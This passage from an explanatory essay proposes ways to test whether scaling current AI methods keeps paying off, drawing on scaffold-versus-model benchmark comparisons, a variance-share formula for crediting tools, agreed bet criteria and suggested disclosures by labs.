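*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people aren't natural symbol processors either. Mathematicians find proofs by intuition and use written equations as external tools, much as language models do. Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in Lean, needed people to translate the problems into it, and reached the silver standard. Its 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the later system also had a year of other improvements.

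Marcus's explanation of Claude Code is easier to test, because a researcher can keep the model and replace the scaffold, the software around it. Liu and Han did this with seven models and three scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On 445 software repair tasks, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across the four models that attempted them, well within the noise. Changing the model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the weakest model solved 11 of the 45 hardest tasks in its first run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the model accounted for 2.7 percent of the variation in success and the scaffold for 0.3 percent, while the tasks themselves accounted for 32 percent.

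Other studies have found larger effects from scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one scaffold and 34 percent with another. Some of these gaps may exist because a scaffold was poorly connected to the test. Liu and Han cite one that went from 19.1 to 73.4 percent after it was connected properly. The type of work also matters. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found steady gains from better tools and specialized subagents when agents wrote whole programs from scratch.

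The repair experiments make it unlikely that Claude Code's elaborate rules are what makes it good. They don't show that a model could manage without symbolic tools, because even mini-SWE-agent lets it run code and tests. Marcus is probably right that today's best systems need such tools, but most of the recent improvement probably came from the models, as his critics argue.

#### A rule to agree on in advance

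The two sides could settle claim D separately from the question of credit. At the end of 2026, they could agree on a fixed list of "today's methods": pretraining, RL, longer reasoning, code execution, search, proof checkers, memory files and teams of agents. A later success would count for D if the system used only methods on the list, and against D if it needed something new, such as a separately trained world model.

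Under this rule, a language model that uses Lean counts as scaling today's methods. Its success would still confirm Marcus's view that pure language models need symbolic help. But he calls hybrids only a starting point and says AI also needs a separate world model. He would be wrong about that if a system built from the list did eight of the ten tasks in his bet.

For credit, researchers could remove parts and measure the loss. *MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a formula for models that run under several scaffolds, with repeated runs:

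$$\text{harness share} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}$$

Here SS_T is the total variation in scores (the sum of squared differences from the average), SS_H is the part due to the scaffold, and SS_MH is the part due to a scaffold suiting some models better than others. The same formula works for a proof checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model scores 10 without the checker and 20 with it, while a new model scores 40 and 70. The total variation is 2,100, of which 400 comes from the checker and 100 from how well it suits each model. The checker's share includes both, so it is 500 / 2,100, or 24 percent, and the rest is due to the model.

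The two sides could agree to credit the model if the share is below a third, the symbolic part if it is above two thirds, and neither alone if it falls in between. They would also have to choose the older model in advance, since a very weak one would exaggerate the new model's contribution. A checker should count as part of the system if the model consulted it throughout its search, but not if it only verifies the finished proof. Even a result that credits the model wouldn't show that its size was responsible.

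### Outcomes that would settle nothing

Some likely events of 2027 would give neither side an advantage, because both expect them:

- **Higher test scores alongside basic mistakes.** Lunt predicts both for 2027, and few proponents would disagree.
- **Wins at many unfamiliar video games.** Lunt expects this too. Ege Erdil, in the November debate that Patel published, went further and predicted that by next year AI will beat any game on Steam, a large online game store. Only the time a system needs to learn each game would divide the two sides.
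- **Another theorem proved with Lean under a mathematician's guidance.** Marcus already accepts that AI can do this.
- **A record training run or record revenue.** Neither shows what the extra compute contributed.
- **No superintelligence by the end of 2027.** This would refute Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, who expects it next year. Many people who accept claim D expect it later, so its absence would say little about D.

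Laundry folding may be a better test. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, while Lunt expects no useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations. But a laundry-folding robot doesn't have to be humanoid, so both could be right unless they first agreed on what counts.

### Tests that opponents design together

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing views design together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) observes that science depends on criticism but rarely requires opponents to resolve their contradictory claims. The method has had mixed results. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project between people worried about an AI catastrophe and skeptics, which narrowed the gap of about 20 percentage points between their forecasts by about one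 point. Discussion alone is unlikely to do much better for claim D, so a collaboration on scaling should focus on results that will arrive within a year or two.

Two sides can agree on an experiment that doesn't test what they disagree about. In Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the mixed results of a contest between two theories "a victory for science", but other researchers complained that it had failed to test the differences between them. A contest between Marcus and a laboratory over the next benchmark score would have the same flaw.

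The bet between Marcus and Brundage is the closest thing to an agreed test of claim D. They already allow the judges to rule on how general the successful systems are, and could also ask them to rule on whether each system used only methods that existed at the end of 2026. This would take little extra work and would help settle claim D whoever wins.

### What laboratories and question-writers would have to publish

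Laboratories could make the tenfold comparison public without revealing the size of any model, since ratios are enough. They would need to publish:

- the ratio of pretraining compute between the two models, how much of it came from a larger model and how much from more data, and which stage mid-training belongs to;
- the predicted loss and scores, which an outside body would hold from before the run;
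- the actual loss on unseen text, and the scores after a named RL method with the same amount of RL compute, over several hundred tasks and several runs;
- the score of the smaller model with the extra money spent on RL;
- the scores without a proof checker or other tools, the cost per task and the number of failed attempts.

A comparison at the frontier would be very expensive, but a developer could run one at a hundredth of that scale, which would still be far larger than the chess experiments. The result would be much better evidence than a comparison of two products that differ in many ways, though skeptics could object that it might not hold for the largest models.

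Forecasting platforms can write questions before any laboratory agrees to disclose the models needed to answer them. A useful question might be, "If a developer discloses, before July 2028, two models that differ tenfold in pretraining compute but had the same later training, will the larger one achieve at least three quarters of its predicted gain?" The question would be void if nobody disclosed such a pair. Its criteria should name the judge, the version of each test, the tools the models may use and the cost limit. A platform could then ask Marcus, LeCun, Sutskever and the laboratory leaders for their probabilities before anyone knows the answer.
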